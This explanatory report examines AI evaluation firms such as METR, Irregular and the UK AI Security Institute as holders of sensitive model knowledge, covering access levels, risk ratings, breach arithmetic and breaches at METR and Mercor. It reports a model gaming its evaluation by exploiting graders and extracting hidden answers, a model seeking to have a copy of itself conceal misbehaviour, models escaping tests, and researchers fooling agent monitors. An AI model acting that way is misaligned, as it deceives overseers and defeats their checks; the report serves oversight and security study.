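# AI Evaluation Firms as Stores of Sensitive Capability Knowledge

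## What do AI evaluation firms do, and what do they come to know?

An AI evaluation firm, or evaluator, is an organisation that tests AI models built by others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other leading developers test their own models before release, but they also give a handful of outside evaluators access, often while a model is still secret. Some of these evaluators are nonprofits, some are venture-backed start-ups, and a few are government institutes (government evaluators). The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, conceded in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely.

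Much of that work is dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The evaluator learns what a new model can do before the developer's customers and rivals do, often in more detail than the developer publishes.

### One test, from access to report

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced systems, published a summary of its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The work began with a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI then gave METR pre-release access to the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

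OpenAI gave METR more than an ordinary customer would get. Besides the final version of the model, it supplied a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safety restrictions. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, which developers normally hide from users. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

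METR then ran the model on a suite of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. Each attempt leaves a transcript of everything the model wrote and did, and the score depends on what the testers find there. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. On one task it hid exploits in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

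METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, which is too wide to be useful. METR did not vouch for any of these figures. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its contemporaries, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It also judged that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's danger thresholds.

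OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. Both sides informally understood that the reviewers would check for confidential material and not alter the conclusions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion based on non-public information. So the public has a short summary, while METR has seen the transcripts, the raw reasoning and OpenAI's accounts of incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

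Software tasks are one of several kinds of test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it took its present name in February 2025. The quickest method is a set of questions whose answers a second model marks against a scheme written by experts. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer system. Specialists also probe the model by hand, and in human uplift studies people attempt harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model, to see whether it helps them more than an internet search would. AISI was working towards a process in which automated checks take a few days and any worrying results lead to manual work that can last several weeks.

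### Why the safeguards come off

Models sold to the public refuse many dangerous requests, and separate filters called classifiers catch others. These safeguards help protect the public, but they make it harder for testers to measure what a model can do. A model that refuses a task may be incapable of it, or may be capable but have learned to decline.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes two ways to test a model with fewer safeguards. The developer can give the evaluator a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, or it can switch off the classifiers. Either method brings the evaluator closer to the upper limit of what the model can do. That limit matters because somebody may find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, soon after release, and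 could then use abilities the safeguards had blocked. A developer that reported only results with safeguards on would make the model look safer than it might prove to be.

AISI's testers go further and try to draw the ability out by rewriting prompts, training the model more on the subject of the test, giving it software tools, and breaking any remaining safeguards. Even so, AISI admitted it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much as a determined attacker might. In cyber tests it disclosed in 2026, AISI had disabled the cyber classifiers on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

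Evaluators often test models with safeguards turned off, but not always. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that testing whether safeguards work requires leaving them on. It also wants security guarantees from any assessor who receives a model with fewer protections than the release version. These guarantees make sense because, during the test, the evaluator's staff can use a model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell in that form.

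### Who does the testing

METR is one of the oldest of these firms. It started as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and its first listed evaluation, of GPT-4 and Claude, dates from March 2023. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although they give it extensive free access to their models. METR's *Updates* record funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its partners in past risk assessments are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists xAI among the companies that have provided access.

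Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the firm's contributions to system cards, the safety documents that developers publish alongside their models. These cards include OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's for Muse Spark, both from 2026. Apollo has also tested models for Anthropic.

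Irregular is the major commercial firm in the field. It runs simulated cyberattacks to test how well a model can carry out attacks and how well it withstands them. Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher at IBM, and Omer Nevo, formerly of Google Research, founded the firm in 2023 as Pattern Labs. It operated in secret until September 2025, when it announced $80 million in funding. According to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, the firm raised the money in two rounds a few weeks apart. The venture firm Sequoia invested in both, and Redpoint, Swish Ventures and several Israeli technology founders joined the larger one.

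At that point Irregular had 25 employees, most of them in Israel, and millions of dollars in revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government were already clients. ComplexDiscovery reports a $450 million valuation, lists Meta as another client and says the firm is based in Tel Aviv, though Irregular's own funding announcement carried a San Francisco dateline. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised on the deal, also named Google DeepMind as a client. A year later the start-up database Startupim gave a headcount of 125, which would be a fivefold increase. Irregular also ran the test environments involved in several of the 2026 incidents in which models reached real outside systems.

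SecureBio, a US nonprofit, specialises in testing what models know and can do in biology. OpenAI's system card for its ChatGPT agent (2025) includes SecureBio's results. The company Gray Swan specialises in breaking safeguards and has an "arena" where members of the public compete to make models misbehave. OpenAI used the arena in testing its o1 model in 2024.

Among government evaluators, AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the London defence institute RUSI. More recently, AISI tested pre-release snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage safety research. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements and has concentrated on national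 security since 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute.

| Evaluator | What it is | Main subject of its tests | Developers it has publicly worked with |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Autonomous work, loss of control | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon; access from xAI |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Scheming, deception, sabotage | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
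| Irregular | Venture-backed company | Cyberattack and defence | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological misuse | OpenAI |
| Gray Swan | Company | Breaking safeguards | OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government evaluator | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomy, safeguards | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| US CAISI | Government evaluator | National security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic |

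The right-hand column is a minimum because it includes only relationships that at least one side has made public. "Worked with" covers anything from a single test to years of collaboration.

### Three levels of access

How much an evaluator learns depends on its access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 specialists in a Google-supported project, use the same three levels.

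With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its responses but cannot see its internals. This is enough to learn what the model can do and what it refuses to do. If the developer also provides a helpful-only version and the raw chain of thought, the evaluator can learn a good deal about how the model reasons when nothing restrains it. Black-box testing only samples the model's behavior, so it can miss rare responses. If a model gives a dangerous, correct answer once in a thousand tries, a tester who asks a hundred times has roughly a 90% chance of never seeing it.

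Grey-box evaluators have partial access to a model's internals. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word-fragment and then choosing one. A grey-box evaluator may see those probabilities as well as the chosen word, and so can estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. The evaluator may also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on data the evaluator chooses, which can bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed. Grey-box access can also reveal trade secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a commercial model's internal design from the probabilities alone.

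White-box access lets the evaluator watch and alter the model's internal calculations as it runs, and retrain it towards any goal. Hurel and colleagues' definition includes access to the training data and to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run a copy. With white-box access, a skilled and dishonest evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. But Charnock and colleagues also point out that a developer can offer white-box tools over an API or on its own premises, so that the weights never leave its servers.

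Researchers disagree about where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Charnock and colleagues count access to the raw chain of thought as black-box, whereas Hurel and colleagues count it as grey-box. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which included this access, was therefore black-box by the first definition and partly grey-box by the second. An evaluator described as having "only black-box access" may have seen the model's raw chain of thought.

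A developer can share many documents with an evaluator while showing it very little of the model. The documents shared at the generous end of Charnock and colleagues' scheme include a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, transcripts of attempts to break the model, and the collections of hostile prompts that the developer uses in safety training. Hurel and colleagues grade the risks of each kind of access in a matrix.

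### What an evaluator ends up holding

METR has published the scheme by which it sorts its own data, which makes it the best-documented case. METR (2026) uses four categories, from least to most sensitive:

1. Published data, such as transcripts and results that anyone can read.
2. Generic model access: unpublished results and transcripts from public models, and the API keys to those models. An API key is a password that lets a program use a model.
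3. Sensitive model access: results and transcripts that come from private models or include hidden chain of thought. The keys in this category open non-public models, hidden chain of thought, or models without their production safeguards.
4. Highly sensitive information: intellectual property and business secrets, for example about a model's architecture and training, release dates, or incidents inside a company.

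The scheme puts data and keys side by side, though losing one is not like losing the other. A stolen transcript is a record of what a model did on some past occasion. A stolen key is the use of the model itself, for as long as nobody notices and cancels it. (The key that thieves took from METR in March 2026 opened only public models.)

The fourth category includes substantive information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that, for its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and learned how those companies used them in-house. METR relied partly on information about the models' architecture to determine whether they could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This matters because developers can monitor only the reasoning they can read. Anthropic also gave METR the unredacted version of its Sabotage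 Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, while the public received a redacted version (METR, 2026). Even the existence of a test is informative, and METR treats both the timing of an evaluation and the name of the developer behind it as secret.

Some evaluators have also seen developers' defences. In March 2026 a METR researcher finished three weeks of work inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with what METR called "modest effort". In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on three weeks of similar work at OpenAI, where they also found new vulnerabilities. Developers invite this work so that they can fix the vulnerabilities, but until they do, the evaluator's notes show how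 to evade the monitoring.

Evaluators also hold the test tasks and answer keys they write. METR shares its tasks fairly widely among its own staff and eventually publishes much of this work. Other evaluators have stronger reasons to withhold theirs. A test stops measuring a model's ability once the model has seen the answers, whether in training or by extracting them during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. In biology or cybersecurity, the answer key may also be hazardous, because it lists what a complete and correct answer must contain. AISI adds that working out how a model might contribute to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might follow them.

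The last item is in the staff's heads, so no one can revoke it. Charnock and colleagues raise the risk that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. METR's confidentiality policy gives some idea of what its staff could reveal by accident, and two of its rules would make sense only if they knew more than is public. It asks them not to remark that no lab has anything close to a given capability, and it warns them about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

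### How much any one firm can see

All this might suggest a vault somewhere with every developer's secrets in it. The public record does not go that far.

No firm is known to see every company's results. Apollo Research comes closest to claiming this. It says it ran evaluations "for all major labs" in 2025, but does not specify there which labs it means or how much each one showed it. METR's published evaluations involve only some of its listed partners. Of the 15 model evaluation reports METR lists up to September 2026, 12 involved the developer, which was always OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models (DeepSeek's and Qwen), which METR examined without the companies' help.

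Evaluators rarely hold model weights. They usually access models through an API, and the Frontier Model Forum advises its members to share only what is necessary and to protect weights and training data. A break-in at an evaluator's office would probably expose keys, transcripts and documents, but not a model.

Outside evaluators often have little time with a model, too. They had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have and catch obvious problems, but they rarely have time to build new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

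Some evaluation firms do work with several competing developers. METR had access to the best internal models of four rival developers in a single exercise in early 2026, and Irregular's client list includes the same four companies. Limits on outside access are also loosening. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues described outsiders who got days rather than weeks and saw little beyond a model's outputs. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave outside researchers three weeks for adversarially testing their internal monitoring systems.

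## Who would want this knowledge, and does concentration make theft worse?

A foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang, a rival developer and a gambler would each want something different from an evaluator's files. Nobody has published an account of what a thief gained from stolen evaluation material. Much of its value therefore has to be inferred from its contents, and cases from outside evaluation offer a partial check on those inferences.

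### What each holding is worth, and to whom

Unpublished test results would mainly interest competitors and states, because criminals gain little from a model's scores, before or after its release. Hurel and colleagues note that the results reveal a developer's "capability landscape and development trajectory". A competitor could see how far behind it was, and on which tasks, in time to speed up its own release. A government could learn roughly when another country's companies would have a model capable of serious cyberattacks. Results lose much of this value when the model goes on sale, because anyone can then test it.

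Transcripts would be more useful to a criminal. If a model broke into a test network, the transcript contains the commands it used. A biology transcript from testing with the safeguards off may contain the dangerous answer itself, and one from a test of the safeguards contains any wording that got past them. A state with its own hackers and weapons scientists needs this help less.

Competitors might want the transcripts for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through large-scale automated querying, and Hurel and colleagues use this case to illustrate model theft. An evaluator's transcripts would probably be a poor substitute for such querying because they are too few and cover too narrow a range of tasks. Hidden chains of thought on long software problems could still help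 a rival improve its model at those problems.

Stolen credentials would be useful to both criminals and states. Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to mount a cyberattack, and anyone who stole the evaluator's key could do the same. In a case Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, which Hurel and colleagues also cite, a criminal with ordinary access used the company's coding tool to automate reconnaissance, collect passwords and enter networks, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations. With a key to an unrestricted model, such an attacker would not have to work around refusals. A state might prefer to use the key quietly for months.

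Unusually, the potential buyers of an evaluator's answer keys include the companies whose models it tests. A developer that trained on the answers would get higher scores without having a better model. (Some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, have also searched for answers themselves.) On a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer that knew the questions could benefit more by training its model to fail them, which would make the model look safe. A biology answer key would also help an amateur attacker, who may be unable to tell a model's correct answers from its mistakes.

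A model's release date is worth little to a spy, but a gambler can quickly profit from it on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on events including AI model launches. Drew, in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, described accounts that bet on OpenAI releasing a new model by December 13, 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. OpenAI has since fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data firm Unusual Whales has flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets around OpenAI events since March 2023, but it relied on signs such as account age and bet size, which don't prove insider trading.

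Other inside information has apparently earned much more. US authorities have charged a Google security engineer with making more than $1 million from bets on what people were searching for, ABC News reported in *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). The engineer's lawyers asked a court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

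None of these people worked for an evaluator. The closest parallel is a KPMG employee who reportedly faces charges over bets on the accounting firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). Like an auditor, an evaluator learns the secrets of several companies, and an employee could bet on a launch date without an accomplice or a buyer for the information. Even a small hint can be enough to bet on. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff that even confirming they lack access to something reveals information by exclusion.

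Training details matter most to other developers, and Anthropic's behaviour suggests how much they matter. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

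METR published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies also withhold material because it is embarrassing or private, so this explanation does not prove that everything redacted would have helped a rival. Still, METR's staff have read evidence that Anthropic considered too useful to its competitors to publish.

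A foreign state with its own AI industry would want the same material. Hurel and colleagues point to a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with economic espionage in 2025. The employee allegedly stole information about the hardware and software in the data centres where Google trains its models.

### RUSI's access–risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues have tried to rate these dangers systematically. They developed their access–risk matrix, which RUSI published in May 2026, through three online workshops between October and December 2025. The participants were AI engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts, including some from the leading developers. They commented on drafts between sessions and, along with other specialists, reviewed the paper early in 2026. The matrix covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and excludes testing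 by government bodies.

The rows of the matrix are kinds of access, from querying a model to using the hardware it runs on. The columns are seven categories of security risk, plus "weaponisation", which the authors treat as a possible outcome of the others. The table below gives their ratings for one row, evaluation data and results.

| Risk category | What happens | Likely culprits | Rating for evaluation data and results |
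|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation | States, competitors | Not applicable |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | States, criminals, competitors, insiders | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by corrupting its training data | States, criminals, competitors, insiders | Low |
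| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the model's safeguards | States, criminals | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive information by mistake | None, since nobody intends it | High |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals the keys or passwords of a legitimate user | States, criminals | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access outlasts the test and an adversary exploits it | States, criminals, compromised evaluators | Not applicable |
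| Weaponisation (outcome) | Someone uses the model to do real harm | States, criminals | Low |

The ratings describe how much this kind of access enables a risk, not how much damage would follow. "High" means that the attack or accident would be much harder without the access, "medium" that the access meaningfully helps, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that evaluation data and results, along with simple querying, carry the lowest overall risk, and that the power to alter a model's internals carries the highest. That order makes some sense, because a thief with a stolen report cannot retrain the model. But they give no formula for the overall ranking, and it does not obviously follow from the individual ratings. Evaluation data has one "high" and three "mediums". Access to a model's configuration, such as the standing instructions its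 developer gives it, has four "mediums" and no "high", yet they do not include it in the lowest-risk group.

The paper calls its ratings indicative and cites training and evaluation data as an example of how subjective they are. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the illustrative incidents come from outside evaluation, because companies disclose few incidents of any kind. The participants also had interests at stake. The paper thanks Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder, among others. Evaluators who want more access have a reason to favour low ratings, while developers who want to limit access have a reason to favour high ones.

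An evaluator's holdings also fall under other rows of the matrix. API credentials come under "environment and scaffolding", which rates "high" for access persistence. A separate row for training data, including the methods a developer used, rates "high" for both capability reconstruction and accidental exposure. METR has held both kinds of material. Even an item with a low rating can help an attacker take the next step. The paper's example is a threat model, which is a developer's account of how somebody might attack or misuse its system.

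Finally, the matrix has no row or column for the number of companies an evaluator serves, so a set of test results gets the same rating whether the evaluator has one client or five.

### What several companies' results reveal together

A thief who stole four companies' results on the same tests could learn things that no single company's results contain. The thief could rank the companies, see which was improving fastest and decide which was most worth robbing. The thief could also spot a trick that fooled the safeguards of all four, which would be worth more than one that worked on a single model.

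METR's study of Anthropic is a small example of how comparing companies' scores can reveal something about one company that its own scores don't show. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

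An evaluator's knowledge of a single company also builds up over time. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used new confidential material and some it had received for an earlier review. Information can be more sensitive when combined, which is why governments sometimes classify a collection of facts that are each unclassified.

The effect is limited because many comparisons become public as soon as the models go on sale, so only the unreleased models, training details and unrepaired weaknesses stay secret. A firm can also keep each client's material separate. METR lets researchers view transcripts only from models they have permission to see, so an intruder who took over one researcher's account might reach only one developer's transcripts. An administrator's account would probably give access to more.

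### A worked example

A numerical example shows how concentration affects the odds. Suppose there are four AI companies, and each evaluator has a 5% chance of being breached in a given year. The 5% is invented, because nobody has published a real rate. Suppose also that a breach exposes everything the evaluator holds, and that a breach at one evaluator doesn't change the chance of a breach at another.

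| Arrangement | Chance that at least one company's secrets get out | Chance that all four companies' secrets get out | Average number of companies exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator serves all four | 5% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Each company has its own evaluator | 18.5% | about 0.0006% | 0.2 |
| Four evaluators each serve all four companies | 18.5% | 18.5% | 0.74 |

Each evaluator has a 95% chance of avoiding a breach in a given year, so the chance that all four avoid one is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%. That leaves the 18.5% chance of at least one breach. When each company has its own evaluator, all four companies lose their secrets only if all four evaluators suffer a breach in the same year. The chance of that is 0.05⁴, or about one in 160,000.

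The average number of companies exposed, shown in the last column, stays the same when everything is put in one place, because each company still runs a 5% risk. Concentration replaces fairly frequent small losses with a rare large one. Overlap raises the average. When four evaluators each hold every company's secrets, each company runs an 18.5% risk, because any of four break-ins could expose it.

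So the choice between one shared evaluator and four separate ones depends on how bad it is to lose everything at once. If losing all four companies' secrets were four times as bad as losing one company's, the expected harm would be the same under both arrangements. If it were ten times as bad, because a thief could learn more by comparing them, the expected harm from the shared evaluator would be two and a half times as great. The shared evaluator would then have to cut its yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 2% to match the separate ones.

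The real field looks most like a milder form of the overlapping arrangement. METR and Irregular have four developers in common, but they run different tests and so hold different information. With overlap, a second evaluator may also catch something the first one missed, a benefit the table leaves out.

The weakest assumption is that the evaluators' risks are independent. Evaluators may use the same cloud company or software, and one attacker may target several of them in a single campaign. Using four evaluators protects against a total loss only to the extent that their risks are separate. Suppose one percentage point of each evaluator's 5% risk comes from a shared flaw that exposes all four at once. The chance that at least one company's secrets get out falls slightly, from 18.5% to about 16%, but the chance that all four companies' secrets get out rises from 0.0006% to about 1%, roughly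 1,600 times as high.

Assuming the same 5% yearly risk for every evaluator is also unrealistic. A firm with four companies' secrets is a better target than a firm with one, and would probably attract more attackers and more capable ones. If its yearly risk rose from 5% to 18.5%, the shared evaluator would no longer have a lower chance of any loss than four separate firms, which was its only advantage over them.

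On the other hand, good security has high fixed costs. A team that watches for intruders around the clock costs much the same whether the firm has one client or four, and a larger firm can more easily pay for it. If four small firms each ran a 10% risk of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 34%, but the chance of all four being breached would be only 0.01%. There is no public data to show whether the extra attackers or the extra money for security matters more.

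### When Meta bought into Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Metz reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). Scale mainly sold human-labelled training data, not evaluations, and its customers included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Meta, which all compete with one another. After the deal, the other developers had to decide whether to keep using a supplier that Meta partly owned.

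Within days, Google, Scale's largest customer, was planning to leave, according to five people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. Ada Derana carried the story as *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work on, and the sources said Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and road maps.

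OpenAI's part in this is less clear. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, first said the company would keep working with Scale, though Fortune (2025) also cited reports that it was already pulling back. Days later OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out the work. According to Metz, a spokesperson said the wind-down had begun before Meta's investment and that OpenAI needed more specialised data than Scale could supply. Google had also been looking for other suppliers for more than a year, but the sources told Reuters that the deal led it to try to move all its key contracts.

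Jackson's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (2025) reported that Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its workforce, and 500 contractors in July. The interim chief executive, Jason Droege, attributed the layoffs to changes in demand. CRN's *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta’s $14.8B Investment* noted that Google and other large clients had halted projects, and that there were questions about how Scale protected its training documents. By September Droege was describing a growing company moving into AI applications and government work, in an interview covered by Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025).

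None of these reports alleges that Meta obtained a rival's secrets, and Scale said it was committed to protecting customer data. The customers acted on the possibility that Meta could obtain them. They had shared Scale with one another and with Meta for years, and the rush to leave began only when Meta bought nearly half of it. The episode is therefore better evidence that developers fear a rival's control of a shared supplier than that they fear sharing a supplier with rivals.

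If an evaluator sold a large stake to one developer, the others would probably react in much the same way, but they might find it harder to leave. Two of the Reuters sources said that Google could move its work quickly because of how data-labelling contracts are structured, and several of Scale's competitors were eager to take the work. Few organisations can test the most capable models securely, so a developer that dropped its evaluator would have fewer alternatives.

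## How have evaluators and other shared suppliers been breached?

Someone stole one of METR's API keys in March 2026, and hackers tried to break into its systems in May. METR has published an account of both incidents and calls them near-misses. That same spring, hackers stole information from Mercor, which supplies training data to several competing AI developers. An online group also began using a restricted Anthropic model that spring, reportedly with information stolen from Mercor and help from a contract worker who evaluated Anthropic's models.

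### The key stolen from METR

The March theft began on a METR researcher's personal cloud server, which METR did not control. The researcher had set up AI agents there and made them reachable over the internet behind a Google login. An AI had written most of the app, which contained a flaw that switched the login off without warning. For several days, anyone who found the site could use it.

METR suspects that the attacker was searching new websites for AI projects like this one, because such projects often hold keys. The attacker got METR's key from one of the agents, set up a way to get back into the server, and ran publicly available models on METR's account for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the developer had given METR the credits for free.

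That comes to nearly $29,000 a day, and METR missed it partly because of the kind of work it does. Large evaluations use so much computing that heavy use looked normal. Tests of unreleased models also produce many error messages about exceeding usage limits, often when nobody has exceeded them, so METR's staff had learned to discount these messages. METR's internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the developer was rejecting for exceeding the limits. METR also did not get a bill, which most companies would have noticed, and it could not cap spending on this kind of key.

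METR eventually realised that the extra usage did not belong to any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. It revoked all the researcher's access, shut the server down, replaced the credentials stored there and told the developer. Calif, METR's security consultant, did its own assessment and confirmed METR's findings. METR concluded that the thief had taken only the one key.

The researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential documents, which limited what the thief could reach. A colleague with a key to an unreleased model could have made the same mistake, and heavy use of that key might have looked just as normal. METR has since clarified its rules against putting its credentials or data on equipment it does not control. It also reviews the security of any app a researcher wants to put on the public internet and has added spending alerts to keys where it can.

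### The attacks on METR in May

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They relied heavily on AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried passwords stolen from other services, and sent phishing messages to trick staff into giving up their logins.

Around the same time, METR accidentally left some unpublished data accessible through its public website for viewing transcripts. The site accepted database queries that should have returned only published material, but a bug made it possible to get around that restriction. METR had intended the database to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but some data from sensitive models was in it by mistake. METR has not said whose models were involved.

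The attackers probed the vulnerable part of the site before METR knew about their campaign. After being warned of the campaign, METR took nearly all its public services offline, including this site, but restored the site a few days later without noticing the bug. The attackers did not probe that part again. METR later learned of the bug from an independent security researcher and paid them a reward.

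METR believes that no private data was taken. To reach the sensitive transcripts, an attacker would have had to find the bug, exploit it, pick out the right files and download them without triggering any error messages, which METR considers highly unlikely. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on METR's logs being complete, and METR has since expanded its logging of database queries.

The attacks came in the same few months that METR published its Frontier Risk Report on four developers' internal models. METR has since hired a security lead and planned to add a full-time security engineer. Its public websites now run separately from its internal systems, so that a mistake on a website cannot expose internal data.

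METR showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing it, and made minor wording changes at their request. The account covers only people trying to break in, and leaves out AI models that escape from tests, as in the three incidents Anthropic reported to its evaluation partner Irregular in July.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor, which supplies training data rather than evaluations, is the closest known case of a breached supplier that held several AI companies' secrets. Founded in 2023 and valued at $10 billion, it recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce the data. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

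The hackers reached Mercor through a supply-chain attack, in which someone plants malicious code in software that many organisations use. The software was LiteLLM, a free tool that connects applications to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group known as TeamPCP first compromised a security scanner called Trivy and used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. The group then published two versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them.

 

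The company behind LiteLLM dates the malicious releases to March 24, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. The Next Web gives March 27 and says the releases stayed online for about 40 minutes. The earlier date fits better with Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which says the intruder was in its systems between March 24 and 30. Mercor told its experts that it had "quickly detected and blocked" the activity, but the intruder still had time to download data.

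Nobody outside the investigation knows how much data the hackers took from Mercor. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' own claims, breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Mercor has not confirmed the figure, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. The total is also a poor guide to how many trade secrets the hackers took, because nearly three-quarters of it would be interviews and identity documents.

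A lawsuit filed on April 1 alleged that the breach had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. In its closing statement on the investigation, Mercor (2026) said the breach affected the sensitive information of only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Both could be true, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

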